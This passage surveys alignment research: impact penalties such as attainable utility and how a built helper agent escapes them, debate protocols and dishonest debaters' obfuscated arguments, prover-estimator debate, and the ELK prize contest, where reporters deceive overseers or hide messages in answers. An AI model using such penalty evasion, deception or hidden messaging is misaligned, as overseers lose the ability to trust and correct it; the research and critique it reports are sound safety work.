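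The fourth condition matters for the version with simulated inaction. The second agent can't behave well in the simulation and badly in reality if the first agent is doing nothing in both. Armstrong concluded that this version effectively becomes an inaction baseline that starts when the second agent does.

The obvious fix is to count the second agent's abilities too. Armstrong objected that designers would first have to define a subagent. If the robot sets a boulder rolling past a button, the boulder has no choice about where it goes. A robot with a fixed program has no choice either, so it is hard to say what the boulder or the robot "could" have done.

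### Whether the baseline or the measure is at fault

Victoria Krakovna, lead author of the 2018 paper on side effects, asked whether the problem came entirely from the stepwise baseline or partly from measuring an agent's options. Her own measure, relative reachability, also concerns options. It averages how much harder it becomes for the agent to reach each possible state of the world, and ignores gains. She expected both measures to resist the attack under an inaction baseline.

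Armstrong's later analysis partly agreed. It also covered an older measure of his called twenty billion questions, which tracks changes in a long list of facts about the world and takes no account of what the agent could do. Leaving simulated inaction aside, he reached these results:

| Measure | Stepwise baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Second agent escapes | Penalty still works |
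| Relative reachability | Second agent escapes | Penalty still works |
| Attainable utility | Second agent escapes | Second agent mostly escapes |

The last entry comes from an example in which a robot starts eight moves from a red button and is penalized if it becomes able to reach the button in fewer than eight. To avoid the penalty, the robot must take a winding 28-move route to its blue button. A second robot can walk straight past the red button and reach the blue one in 9 moves without triggering the penalty, because the first robot is still eight moves away. Building the second robot is therefore worthwhile if it takes fewer than 19 turns. The second robot still must not step on the red button, so the penalty now only prevents pressing the button, not gaining the ability to press it.

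Penalties for losing abilities are harder to evade by building a second agent. If the first robot has to give up its own legs to complete the second, it can no longer reach the red button itself, so it must keep the second robot under its orders to avoid the penalty. This is why relative reachability still works in this case under the inaction baseline. But returning to that baseline also brings back a known flaw, in which the agent saves the vase and then breaks it.

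### Doubts about how free the second agent is

A contributor to the Alignment Newsletter, a research digest, doubted that the second agent would be as free as Armstrong claimed. To the contributor, having to balance out every change in the first agent's abilities seemed a heavy restriction, and weakening the first agent should itself incur a large penalty. If a specialised helper were easier to build than a general one, building the general one might also use up the chance to do better on every auxiliary goal.

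Armstrong replied that the second agent has the same main goal as the first, while the penalty still refers to the first agent, which is cooperating. In a more mathematical post, he argued that the second agent has to follow a special policy for only one turn. It takes itself apart if the first agent switches to an auxiliary goal on that turn, and otherwise it is no longer restricted. This answers the doubt for the one-turn comparison, but under the inaction baseline the restrictions persist and there may be many of them.

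Some of the disagreement came from confusion. On 24 February 2020, Armstrong replaced most of the series with a single illustrated post. He said that the original was messy, that people hadn't understood it, and that he had discovered key ideas while writing it. Another forum user found a flaw in the new post's section on simulated inaction, and Armstrong corrected it. Turner likewise said, in a review of his own 2018 post, that he had spent much of a year thinking about how badly it explained his ideas.

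### Turner's replies

Turner accepted the attack, which lets the agent make the formula's estimate of its power differ from its real power, and called it the main open challenge in measuring impact. Three days after the illustrated post, he proposed using the agent's main goal as the only auxiliary goal. A second agent that held the first agent's ability to make paperclips constant would then defeat the first agent's purpose in building it.

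Armstrong found a way around this too, which Turner credited originally to a commenter called Ofer. Suppose the second robot takes 10 turns to build. If the first robot builds without pausing, the second is ready after turn 11's predecessor, turn 10, but its program makes it spend turn 11 holding the first robot still. If the first robot pauses for a turn, the second is ready after turn 11 and isn't programmed to hold the first still. Either way, paperclip production starts on turn 12. Continuing to build therefore gives the first robot no measured advantage over pausing, so there is no penalty.

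Turner expected this problem to turn out to be a fixable design choice, as earlier ones had after critics said they doomed AUP. That record is some evidence for his view, but he agreed that this problem had survived all his other improvements.

Krakovna raised a different objection, that the new version could not prevent side effects even in principle. Turner answered that he was concerned with superintelligent systems, which he thought might cause harm mainly by gaining power. She replied with the counterexample of an AI that earns reward by designing viruses in a laboratory. The formula would penalise the AI for reading biology textbooks, because that makes it better at its job, but not for letting a virus escape and kill everyone, because that doesn't. About a year later Turner wrote that this formula was worse than one averaging over many goals, and that he was pessimistic about finding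 a simple replacement.

### Can a penalty be neutral, safe and useful?

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had raised a broader objection in the comments on Turner's original post. He doubted that any impact penalty could be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the AI do useful work. He pointed out that a fixed penalty of 1.01 for every action except doing nothing would meet nearly all of Turner's stated requirements, but the agent would never do anything. Shah guessed that AUP would either rule out designing a robot to care for elderly people as too impactful, or need a penalty so loose that it also allowed some catastrophe.

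Turner replied that it is hard to tell "it really can't be done" from "I don't presently see how to do it". He had worked on the idea for two months and doubted he had spent even five minutes trying to make it less strict. He also thought AUP would give the agent some sensitivity to human wishes, because the agent would avoid changing the chance that people switch it off. Shah said the more the design relied on this, the less independent of human values it became. He admitted he had no proof, but wanted anyone making a proposal to explain why his argument did not apply to it.

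Turner's most direct answer, which came later, was that designers could start with a very large λ and lower it until the agent did something useful. Suppose a useful plan and a catastrophic one each earn a reward of 1, with scaled penalties of 2 and 20. Any λ between 0.05 and 0.5 allows the useful plan and blocks the catastrophic one. This works only if the formula penalizes catastrophes far more than useful work, and the compensating robot removes that difference. If the robot can reduce the catastrophic plan's penalty to 0, no value of λ will block that plan.

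Paul Christiano questioned whether low impact was the right aim. He expected people to need AI's help managing a fast-changing world, and asked in what sense the terrible outcomes would have more impact than the intended ones.

### Impact penalties since then

Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that AUP also produced cautious behaviour in more complex worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which patterns of cells grow and die. Nayebi adapted the penalty as one of his five terms. More recently, *HarvestBench* (2026) applied the idea to agents built on language models. It cites both relative reachability and AUP as forerunners, and tests whether the agents will spend fuel to avoid killing animals when their instructions never mention the harm.

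*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies agents that do each other favours at the expense of an absent team. When the experimenters penalised harmful favours, the share of trap favours that did harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of all favours that agents granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. This is a mild version of the conflict between safety and usefulness that Shah described, and it appeared even though the penalty was not neutral but was defined in terms of the harm itself.

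Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the shape of Turner's formula but replace the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller AI models. An action's penalty is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious default. The system also adjusts λ as it goes:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

Here α is the rate of violations the operators will tolerate, and η sets the size of each adjustment to λ. If α is 5%, η is 1 and every violation counts as a loss of 1, then λ rises by 0.95 after a violation and falls by 0.05 after a safe action, so 19 safe actions cancel one violation. In a test on software repairs, weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent that was trying to do harm, and violations stayed close to the target rate.

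The method guarantees something only about the long-run rate of violations that someone observes. That is useful for frequent, recoverable mistakes but does not rule out a single irreversible one. A second agent could also cause harm without being penalized. If a coding agent wrote a program that became harmful only later, and every overseer scored it the same as the cautious default, the penalty would be zero.

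## Giving AI debaters limited computing power

Overman and Bayati's overseers can restrain an agent only if at least one of them recognises a bad action. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, an oversight protocol in which two AIs argue about the answer to a question, each trying to expose the other's mistakes, and a person decides who won. Developers would train both AIs to win, hoping that a lie is harder to defend than the truth.

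*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer says that one function returns the wrong value. The first AI traces the calculation to defend it, and the reviewer objects to a step that relies on a library of shared code. The first AI quotes the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the installed version is different. The judge can check which version is installed without reading the rest of the program.

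### What perfect debaters could settle

Suppose a board game lasts 20 turns, with ten possible moves each turn, and one debater claims that the first player can force a win. Checking this directly could mean following 100 billion billion lines of play. Instead, the debaters can play the game, and the judge only has to look at the final position. If both play perfectly, the first player wins exactly when the claim is true.

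Irving, Christiano and Amodei used this idea to prove that a debate between perfect players can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time. Without a second AI to raise objections, the same judge could handle only problems in NP, which have solutions that are quick to check, such as a completed sudoku. Researchers believe NP is much smaller than PSPACE.

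The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. A debater that cannot see 20 turns ahead may lose a game it should have won, and the judge then learns only which debater played better. Critics therefore asked what an honest debater could still prove with limited computing power.

### Trials with people

In *Debate update* (2020), Elizabeth Barnes and Christiano described trials in which people played both the debaters and the judge. Mark Xu, Chris Painter, Mihnea Maftei and Ronny Fernandez took part in many of the debates, and the researchers also hired contractors. The debaters argued about physics problems, including ones about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one.

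The dishonest side found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them:

| What went wrong | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| The dishonest debater avoided giving precise answers | Both sides state explicit claims and objections, and the next round is about one of them |
| Claims that were each correct added up to a misleading impression | The debaters can also argue about which answer the claims support |
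| People could not agree on what made a statement "true" | The debaters argue about which of two answers is better |
| The dishonest debater later changed what a statement meant | The opponent can question a saved copy of the debater, which does not know where the debate went next |
| The dishonest debater kept returning to the same question | Choosing the next topic costs points |
| Exaggerated confidence usually won | The debaters score points for accurate probabilities |

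To see how the last change works, suppose that a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead compared the logarithms of the two probabilities. The honest debater then falls behind by 0.02 points when the claim is true and gets ahead by 5.3 points when it is false, so she is ahead by about 0.09 points on average.

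They could not fix one problem, which they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can give a long argument containing an error that neither debater knows how to locate. They illustrated it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The honest debater says the number has smaller factors because a quick test shows it is not prime, and proves that the test works. The dishonest debater says the number has no prime factor below some number X and none above X either.

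One of these two statements must be false, but the honest debater cannot say which. If she could always tell which half of a range contained a factor, she could keep halving the range and find the factor in about a thousand steps, but the example assumes that factoring the number is too hard for her. She can only say that there is an error somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about her proof.

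Having the judge check random steps works only for some arguments. If a single error among a million steps is enough to ruin an argument, 100 checks have a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. But 100 checks will almost certainly find an error in a bad argument if the conclusion fails only when at least 10% of the steps are wrong. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges could trust only arguments that were either fairly short or able to survive many errors. They believed that many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument.

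The researchers did not think the factoring example would fool anyone, since the honest debater could explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. The physics questions worried them more. They thought obfuscated arguments were possible for every question they had been studying, and the honest arguments were long and fragile too. Two of the honest arguments already had about 30 claims each when less than half of each had been written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to favour the honest side, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable. An expert can be justifiably confident without being able to write an argument that a layperson could check, because some of that confidence comes from experience.

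If the debaters have only a manageable amount of computing power, debate is guaranteed to solve only problems in the complexity class MA, rather than all of PSPACE. Roughly, MA contains the problems for which someone can write out a proof that a judge can check using random numbers. Debate then adds little, because each debater could write out the whole proof and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read it.

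The 2018 proof is still correct, so this is an assumption gap. It is also a feasibility gap, because the honest strategy may need a computation that nobody can carry out. The people who found the weakness wanted debate to work. Christiano had helped to invent debate, and Irving commented on drafts of the report. Barnes and Christiano credited Irving and others with raising the general worry several years earlier, and added evidence that people arguing in ordinary language could often exploit the weakness. It is less clear how often AI debaters would do so. Barnes later said that the honest debaters in her trials might have used the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

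### Writing out every step

One way to prevent obfuscation is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) takes this approach. A later post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, explains the basic protocol using a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. In this example, a person has to judge, among other things, whether each study has clear mistakes in its methods.

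1. The first AI carries out the review and writes down every step. Wherever the review needs a human judgement, it predicts what a person would say.
2. The second AI points to one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step. The first AI wins if the step is right and loses if it is wrong.

If the review takes 10,000 steps, a person makes one judgement instead of thousands. Whichever side it is on, the honest AI needs only slightly more computing power than the review, even if its opponent uses vastly more, so it can check every step and find any error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended the protocol to human judgements that vary from one occasion to the next, and formalised their main theorem for that case in the proof assistant Lean.

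But a full list of steps may be far too long to write. In the software example, the first AI would have to document every piece of its code thoroughly enough to answer every plausible objection in advance. An AI may also have learned shortcuts that people cannot follow. If it solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each step takes 1,000 more to explain to a person, the full argument has about a million steps.

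The debaters could save work by breaking the argument down only where they disagree. The first AI would write its own 1,000 steps, the second would choose one, and the first would explain only that one in another 1,000 steps, for a total of 2,000. But this brings back the original problem, because if one of the first 1,000 steps is wrong and neither AI knows which, the second may have to examine the explanations of all 1,000.

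*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests letting the second AI challenge the first to solve related problems, to show that problems of that kind can be solved. The second AI would build these problems around answers it already had. This works in some of the post's examples and fails in others. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead drops the second debater, so that a single AI has to prove its answer to the judge.

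### Making the first debater find the error

Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol, lets the debaters break down only part of the argument but changes who has to find the error. The prover, Alice, defends an answer, and the estimator, Bob, only has to say how likely her claims are to be true.

1. Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob gives the probability that each one is true. He can make his estimate for one depend on whether the earlier ones are true.
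3. Alice chooses a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen claim, until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

Alice gains points in proportion to Bob's error if he is wrong in the direction she said, and loses points if he is wrong in the other direction. In the rounds before the person's verdict, the protocol compares Bob's estimate for a claim with his estimates for the parts that support it. Bob's score is always the opposite of Alice's.

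Suppose that Alice defends a false answer with ten claims, all of which would have to be true. One is false, but neither of them knows which. Under the old rules, Bob had to pick it out. Now he can give each claim a 90% chance of being true, while adding that they cannot all be true. If Alice chooses one at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false:

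0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

She gains nothing on average, and saying that 90% is too high would not help her either.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues aimed to prove soundness and completeness. Soundness means that when Alice lies, some version of Bob can keep her average score close to zero without using much more computing power than she does. Completeness means that an honest Alice can always earn at least a small positive score if she knows whether each of her claims is true and has a stable argument. An argument is stable if small errors in the probabilities of its parts do not greatly change the probability of the conclusion. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a forum post about the paper, describes an argument in which someone who is 90% sure of each part should be, say, 95% sure of the conclusion.

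Stability matters because Bob could otherwise deny Alice's true conclusion by slightly lowering the probability of each part of her argument, and she would gain little by pointing out any one of these errors. If honest arguments are unstable, the protocol rejects them. The authors think this makes the protocol less useful but not less safe.

The soundness proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but nobody could run its procedure for constructing him, because it needs the true answers at every stage. Developers would have to hope that training finds him. The computing power that the proof allows Bob also grows at least fourfold with each extra claim Alice makes in a round, so she can make only a few claims per round.

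### What the forum readers said

Barnes replied on the Alignment Forum that the technical work had really impressed her but the paper's title was "a bit misleading". She did not think the result should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. Irving answered, "I agree with this!" Barnes believed the authors would change the title in the second version. The July 2026 version still has the same title, although in the abstract the authors claim only to mitigate the problem. They had also written in their forum post that the paper does not settle whether most questions have stable arguments.

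Jacob Pfau, another researcher working on debate, asked Barnes why the result should not change people's views. She said she had always seen the problem of obfuscation as how to tell honest arguments from dishonest ones. Nobody doubted that a judge who ignored every possibly obfuscated argument could avoid being fooled. She thought the new protocol did not solve the examples in the 2020 report. She wanted one that could identify when the debaters would know where an error was if there were one, as they would with the proof about prime numbers. Even that would not achieve the aim of eliciting latent knowledge, which is to reveal everything an AI knows, because an AI may know things it cannot support with any argument people understand.

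This seems a fair objection to the title. A judge who rejected everything would also never reward a liar, so the protocol's value depends on how many honest arguments it accepts. To investigate this, Pfau suggested having two debaters who can see a textbook proof argue about whether it uses a particular theorem, in front of a judge who cannot see the proof. He was unsure what independent evidence would look like here.

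Another reader, Gurkenglas, asked what would happen if Alice knew where the error was and Bob did not. Irving replied that the protocol is meant for debaters with similar knowledge and abilities, such as two copies of one model. If Alice were a much stronger model, she could probably make arguments that Bob could not defend against. The mathematics contained this assumption of similar debaters, but Irving admitted that the authors had not stated it clearly, because they had taken it for granted for years.

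Charlie Steiner raised a third objection, asking what would happen if human judges always rated cheerful claims as probable and gloomy ones as improbable. Irving agreed that a systematic bias could make the method unsafe before the debate mattered, though some protocols might cope with certain biases. He was particularly concerned about developers using such methods to supervise AI safety research, since people like to believe that new safety schemes will work.

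### A mistake in the theorem

The paper's definition of stability was wrong, so its main theorem failed. None of the 17 comments on the post identified this more basic problem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the mistake, fixed it and became co-authors. The corrected version is dated 23 July 2026, 401 days after the forum post, though they may have found the mistake earlier. Barnes had examined what the stability condition would rule out, which is a different task from checking whether the proof follows from it.

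The original definition limited the errors in Bob's conditional probabilities, which are his estimates for each claim given the answers to earlier ones. The new definition limits the errors in his overall probability for each claim. An argument is now ρ-stable if

error in the conclusion ≤ ρ × largest error in any part

Suppose a conclusion rests on ten studies and fails only if at least five are wrong. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the average number of wrong studies is 0.1. Five or more can be wrong at most 2% of the time, because a higher rate would push the average above 0.1. ρ is therefore 2. If the conclusion instead needs all ten studies to be right, it could fail as often as 10% of the time, so ρ is 10.

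In the corrected proof, an honest Alice earns at least

1 / ρ^(d + 1)

where d is the number of times she breaks a claim into parts. If d is 5, this is 1/64 when ρ is 2 and one millionth when ρ is 10. A dishonest Alice earns close to zero, so in the second case training would have very little difference to learn from.

Barnes had pointed out that the 2025 condition excluded any argument in which errors could accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be right. The corrected condition can include such arguments, but the guaranteed reward for making them shrinks quickly as the proof gets longer.

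### Evidence that fails together

The 2025 version also offered a way to make arguments stable. For each human judgement an argument needed, Alice would find several independent pieces of evidence, and the protocol would take a majority vote. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* (2026), by a forum user who gave their age as 14, examines what happens if the evidence is not independent.

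If the ten studies are independent and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, five or more will be wrong about once in 40 million cases. But suppose all ten used the same database, which is faulty 1% of the time, and have no other source of error. Each study still looks 99% reliable, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the problem. When the database is faulty, all ten studies are wrong, so the conclusion is wrong 1% of the time. Adding more studies based on the same database would not help.

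A much weaker connection also limits the benefit of adding votes. If r is the correlation between the errors of any two votes, then n votes are worth only as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. This figure comes from comparing how much the average of the votes varies in the two cases. With r = 0.01, 100 votes are worth about 50 independent votes, 1,000 are worth 91 and 10,000 are worth 99. The total can never reach 100.

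How much this matters depends on how reliable each judgement has to be. If each vote is wrong 1% of the time and r is 0.01, the note's worst-case method gives a failure rate of about 1 in 2,400, no matter how many votes there are. That rate would be good enough for many single decisions, but not for an argument that needs thousands of judgements to be right.

The note does not claim to have discovered the gap. The paper had already said that asking the judge more questions cannot establish independence, and had called this a limitation. The note adds a specific way the construction can fail and a measure of the damage. As a partial remedy, it suggests estimating the correlation from past debates and distrusting the vote if the correlation is too high. A liar could defeat this by behaving well until it had built up a good record.

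The corrected definition of stability avoids part of the problem, because the 2% limit in the ten-study example holds no matter how the studies' errors are related. But anyone who needs the much lower failure rate that independent studies would give still has to show that the studies are independent.

### Training the prover and the estimator

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train AIs with prover-estimator debate. They used small Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and reading-comprehension questions about passages often several thousand words long. The prover defended an answer, and larger models stood in for the human judge. The researchers updated the estimator after every batch of debates and the prover after every five.

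Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed at around 0.6, and the 3-billion-parameter model's probabilities in a sample debate were all close to 50%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative or near zero. Its behaviour hardly changed, and its smaller claims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support.

The abstract describes a "fundamental incentive–optimization mismatch", meaning that training may not find the honest behaviour that the theory rewards. Guan and Hou also argued that small models were not the only cause of the failures, but their experiment gives weak support for this. They list model size as a limitation, and training the largest model for 120 rounds took four days. The protocol requires giving the estimator the opposite of the prover's reward, but they trained it to match the larger models' verdicts.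 They also kept the debates short and did not test obfuscated arguments.

Guan and Hou said their results do not refute the protocol. If the prover barely learns anything, the experiment cannot show what a capable prover would do under these incentives. It does show that the right rewards were not enough to get small models to debate usefully.

Other work on debate has given better results. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind's alignment team found that a single model trained on another model's ratings learned to exploit the model rating it in every setup they tried. Debate reduced this on the tasks they studied.

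Such results do not show that debate can cope with obfuscated arguments. Irving said in 2025 that most experiments since the human trials had been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes recommended having well-trained human judges study each debate closely and checking whether they almost always reach the right answer. Testing only whether debate beats some other method by a statistically significant margin requires many debates, which leaves less time to examine each one.

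## Prize contests with a proposer and a breaker

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means getting an AI to report what it knows rather than what a person would believe. Barnes thought that even a better debate protocol would not achieve this. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which had published the story of the diamond in the vault, offered cash prizes for ELK training methods that its researchers could not break with objections they already had.

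### The builder and the breaker

The contest grew out of the builder-and-breaker game that Christiano and colleagues played against themselves. The breaker describes a possible world in which training could produce a dishonest reporter (the reporter is the part of the AI that answers questions). The builder can then argue that this world is impossible, or that training would produce the honest reporter anyway. If the argument works, the breaker has to find another world. Otherwise the builder needs a new method.

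To win, the breaker must show that the AI understands the question, gives a clearly wrong answer and knows that it is wrong. Suppose the AI swaps the diamond for a fake, correctly predicts that the camera will keep showing a diamond, and tells people that the real one is still there. That meets all three conditions. If a thief only shaved a sliver off the diamond, people could argue about whether "the diamond" was still there, so the case would not count.

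In one round, the builder asks a person to operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then supply the correct answers. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits one, and an observer who thinks of only three others sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer will give wrong answers during training, and the training will correct it. The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a more careful person, who checks all 100. This reporter passes training but still misses tampering that depends on physics no human knows.

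The builder then gives people AI assistants to help them learn the physics. The breaker answers that teaching people everything the vault's AI knows might take far more computing power than training that AI did. This counts as a failure because Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that adds little to the cost of ordinary training. Developers might otherwise build the cheaper, unsafe system.

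### The rules of the contest

According to the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022), an entry won at least $5,000, even without solving ELK, if it survived every counterexample published so far, so that the breaker would need a new one. The top prize of $50,000 was for an idea that ARC had not considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break.

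The standard could rise during the contest. If several people submitted similar ideas, ARC might publish the idea with a counterexample, which later entries would also have to address. ARC had already answered several outsiders' proposals in this way, and it paid four people a total of $11,000 for ideas they had proposed before the contest.

ARC also told entrants that the breaker would usually assume the AI does whatever earns the best score in training. Critics had applied the same assumption to Hibbard's smiling faces and Harms's formula for power. Entrants could email a rough outline and ask whether it might qualify.

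In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, Holden Karnofsky, a member of ARC's board, encouraged people to enter. He said the contest existed mostly to find people ARC might hire, and warned that most entrants would spend more than half their time trying to understand the rules. He had asked basic questions about a draft of the ELK report, including why some very simple methods would not work. ARC had assumed that readers could see why, and it added explanations.

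### An idea that went through the whole cycle

One entry proposed penalising a reporter whose answers change abruptly. ARC credited this idea to Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the first round, the largest prize anyone received.

Suppose a robber blocks the camera with a screen that plays a film of the untouched room, then steals the diamond. The screen takes 1 second to put up on the first attempt, and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before. If the camera takes a picture every 3 milliseconds, it catches the ninth screen going up, which takes about 4 milliseconds. The tenth takes about 2 milliseconds, so it can go up between two pictures.

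An honest reporter answers that the diamond is gone after all ten robberies. The human simulator, which gives the answer a person watching the video would believe, answers that it is gone after the first nine and safe after the tenth. The ninth and tenth robberies are almost identical, so a penalty for changing the answer between similar situations would penalize the human simulator but not the honest reporter.

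To apply the penalty, developers have to measure how similar two situations are. The simplest way is to compare the prediction model's internal states. The breaker therefore imagines a prediction model that describes the world in sentences. "The diamond is on the pedestal" and "the diamond is not on the pedestal" differ by one word, so the model's internal states are very similar. The honest reporter has to reverse its answer when "not" appears, so it is penalized. If the camera shows the same picture in both cases, the human simulator gives the same answer twice and avoids the penalty, which therefore favours it over the honest reporter.

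The builder might try to repair this by making the prediction model store its information more smoothly, so that a small change in its internal state always makes a small change in what the camera shows or in what happens next. In *ELK prize results* (2022), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) doubted that information can always be stored this way. The world can also change abruptly. For example, a slightly faster ball may get over a hill that a slightly slower one rolls back down, leaving the two far apart a few seconds later. ARC had not seen or found any definition of smoothness that avoided these problems.

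### What the other entrants tried

The most popular idea was to reward a reporter whose answers help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the prediction model's internal state. Proposers hoped that honest answers would be the simplest useful ones.

But the reporter could hide messages in its answers. If people cannot check the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, the reporter can use those answers to send any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 messages. ARC thought a reporter could nearly always do something like this, so an entry that failed this way earned only an honourable mention.

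Better entries restricted the wording of the answers and required them to be consistent with each other. They still failed in the worst case, as the simpler versions did. But to break them, ARC had to make the new pessimistic assumption that the reporter could hide its message in a consistent story about things nobody had observed, such as events on the dark side of the Moon. These entries won prizes because they required this assumption.

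In *ELK sub note-taking in internal rollouts*, one entrant agreed that hidden messages were the biggest flaw in his proposal and published a fuller version with some possible answers.

Other ideas failed in similar ways:

| Idea | How a dishonest reporter could get round it |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with what is really happening | Choose at random among stories that fit the video |
| Penalise the reporter for using many parts of the prediction model | Imitate a person, if that needs fewer parts than finding the truth |
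| Compress the prediction model's information before the reporter sees it | Make the compressed version a record of what a person would believe |
| Alter the model so that one answer changes, and check that the other answers change sensibly | Detect the alteration and invent a consistent story |
| Make the prediction model more capable in small steps, updating an honest reporter each time | Start imitating people when the model develops a new way of predicting |

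### What the results say about the process

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* (2022) records that the first round covered 30 proposals from 25 people and paid out $70,000. Karnofsky would have received another $15,000, but his seat on the board made him ineligible. Nobody won the $50,000 prize.

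About 90% of the entries fell into a few families. The results list individuals or teams 29 times under six winning ideas, including 16 times under the idea of helping a second AI. ARC found some new tricks and counterexamples, but its researchers had already considered most of the approaches and were surprised by how much the entries overlapped.

This might mean that ARC had searched thoroughly and few good ideas remained. But the entrants had all read the same long report, which contained ARC's own examples of moves by both sides. Some also discussed their ideas over meals and at weekend retreats, and one entrant later accepted that this might have made people's thinking less independent. The sixteen similar entries are therefore weaker evidence than separate discoveries would be.

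The judging was also less exact than the rule suggests. Some entries failed because of counterexamples with the same structure as a published one but different details, and ARC was unsure whether these counted as new. For compression, ARC was not sure that its own counterexample was possible, because the simplest version required the reporter to list every possible world. ARC said that it had made many "fuzzy judgment calls", had applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and had no time to correct its mistakes.

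The same organisation wrote the rules, acted as the breaker and chose the winners. It invited entrants to publish their proposals but did not publish all of them itself, so outsiders cannot check how consistently it applied the rule.

### Whether the worst case is the right standard

The breaker can defeat a method by describing one possible world where it fails, however unlikely that world is. Suppose one method would work in 90% of the worlds that researchers find plausible, and another would work in 10%. If both have a counterexample, the breaker defeats both, and the game gives no reason to prefer the better one. One entrant objected that it would be more natural to rank methods by how much they reduce the chance of disaster.

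Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a blog post for general readers, warns that many of the objections will seem "speculative or nitpicky or bizarre". It describes a proposal to penalise complicated reporters, on the grounds that an honest reporter only has to translate what the AI already knows. If translating takes 1,000 lines of code and imitating a person takes 50,000, the penalty favours honesty. But in the breaker's world, the AI thinks about the vault atom by atom, so translating takes more than 50,000 lines. Christiano and colleagues admitted that this example was not particularly realistic, but thought that translation might be complicated for real models too.

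They defended the standard partly because it makes methods quick to criticise, and partly because a method that works for human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, before anyone could develop another. Karnofsky thought theorists could otherwise easily spend years on insights that only seemed important, whereas in this game they could expect to reject ideas every day. Even if no method survives, experimenters can learn from the counterexamples what kinds of failure to look for.

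These are good reasons to use the game to find flaws, but weaker reasons to use it to choose which methods developers should try. ARC cautioned that failing to win a prize was not a consistent sign that an idea had little value.

In December 2021, Christiano had estimated a chance of perhaps 50% that ELK can be solved in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. The contest did not produce a solution. The research group EleutherAI later took up ELK as practical work on what existing models know. In 2025, David Matolcsi published a post about a remaining obstacle in ARC's research, estimating very low probabilities. The worst-case problem appears to be still open in 2026, though the main evidence is that nobody seems to have announced a solution that other researchers accept.

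### The AI Alignment Awards

Another pair of contests had a broader question and no fixed test for judging entries. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* invited essays of up to 500 words, plus supporting material, on the shutdown problem and on goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The organisers mainly wanted to attract people who had never done alignment research, and offered up to $100,000 for an exceptional entry. They planned to have students and other junior researchers screen the entries if there were many, and to pass the best ones to four senior judges, including Soares and Wentworth.

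An entry could point out a new difficulty or define a problem more precisely, so critics could win as well as proposers. ARC's contest had mostly paid people for proposals, which its own staff then tried to break.

*Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (2023) reports 118 submissions and seven final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000, totaling $61,000. Thornley won the top prize for an early version of his work on the shutdown problem. Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for the impossibility proof about sane bets and indifference. Soares expected the proof to help researchers examine later designs by asking which of its two conditions each one gives up and why.

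Some prizes rewarded understanding of the problem more than a workable idea. Thane Ruthenis, who had also won an ARC prize, received $11,000 for an entry on goal misgeneralisation. Wentworth wrote that the proposal was not particularly promising but showed an unusually strong grasp of one part of the problem.

Before the results came out, several researchers questioned the choice of judges. One estimated that the four judges had between them only one first-author paper at a leading machine learning conference, and thought the panel would look strange to people in that field. Holtman objected to calling an essay competition a research contest. He also said that Soares and Wentworth both believed alignment needed a scientific revolution, and wondered how they would treat less radical proposals. He offered to join the panel.

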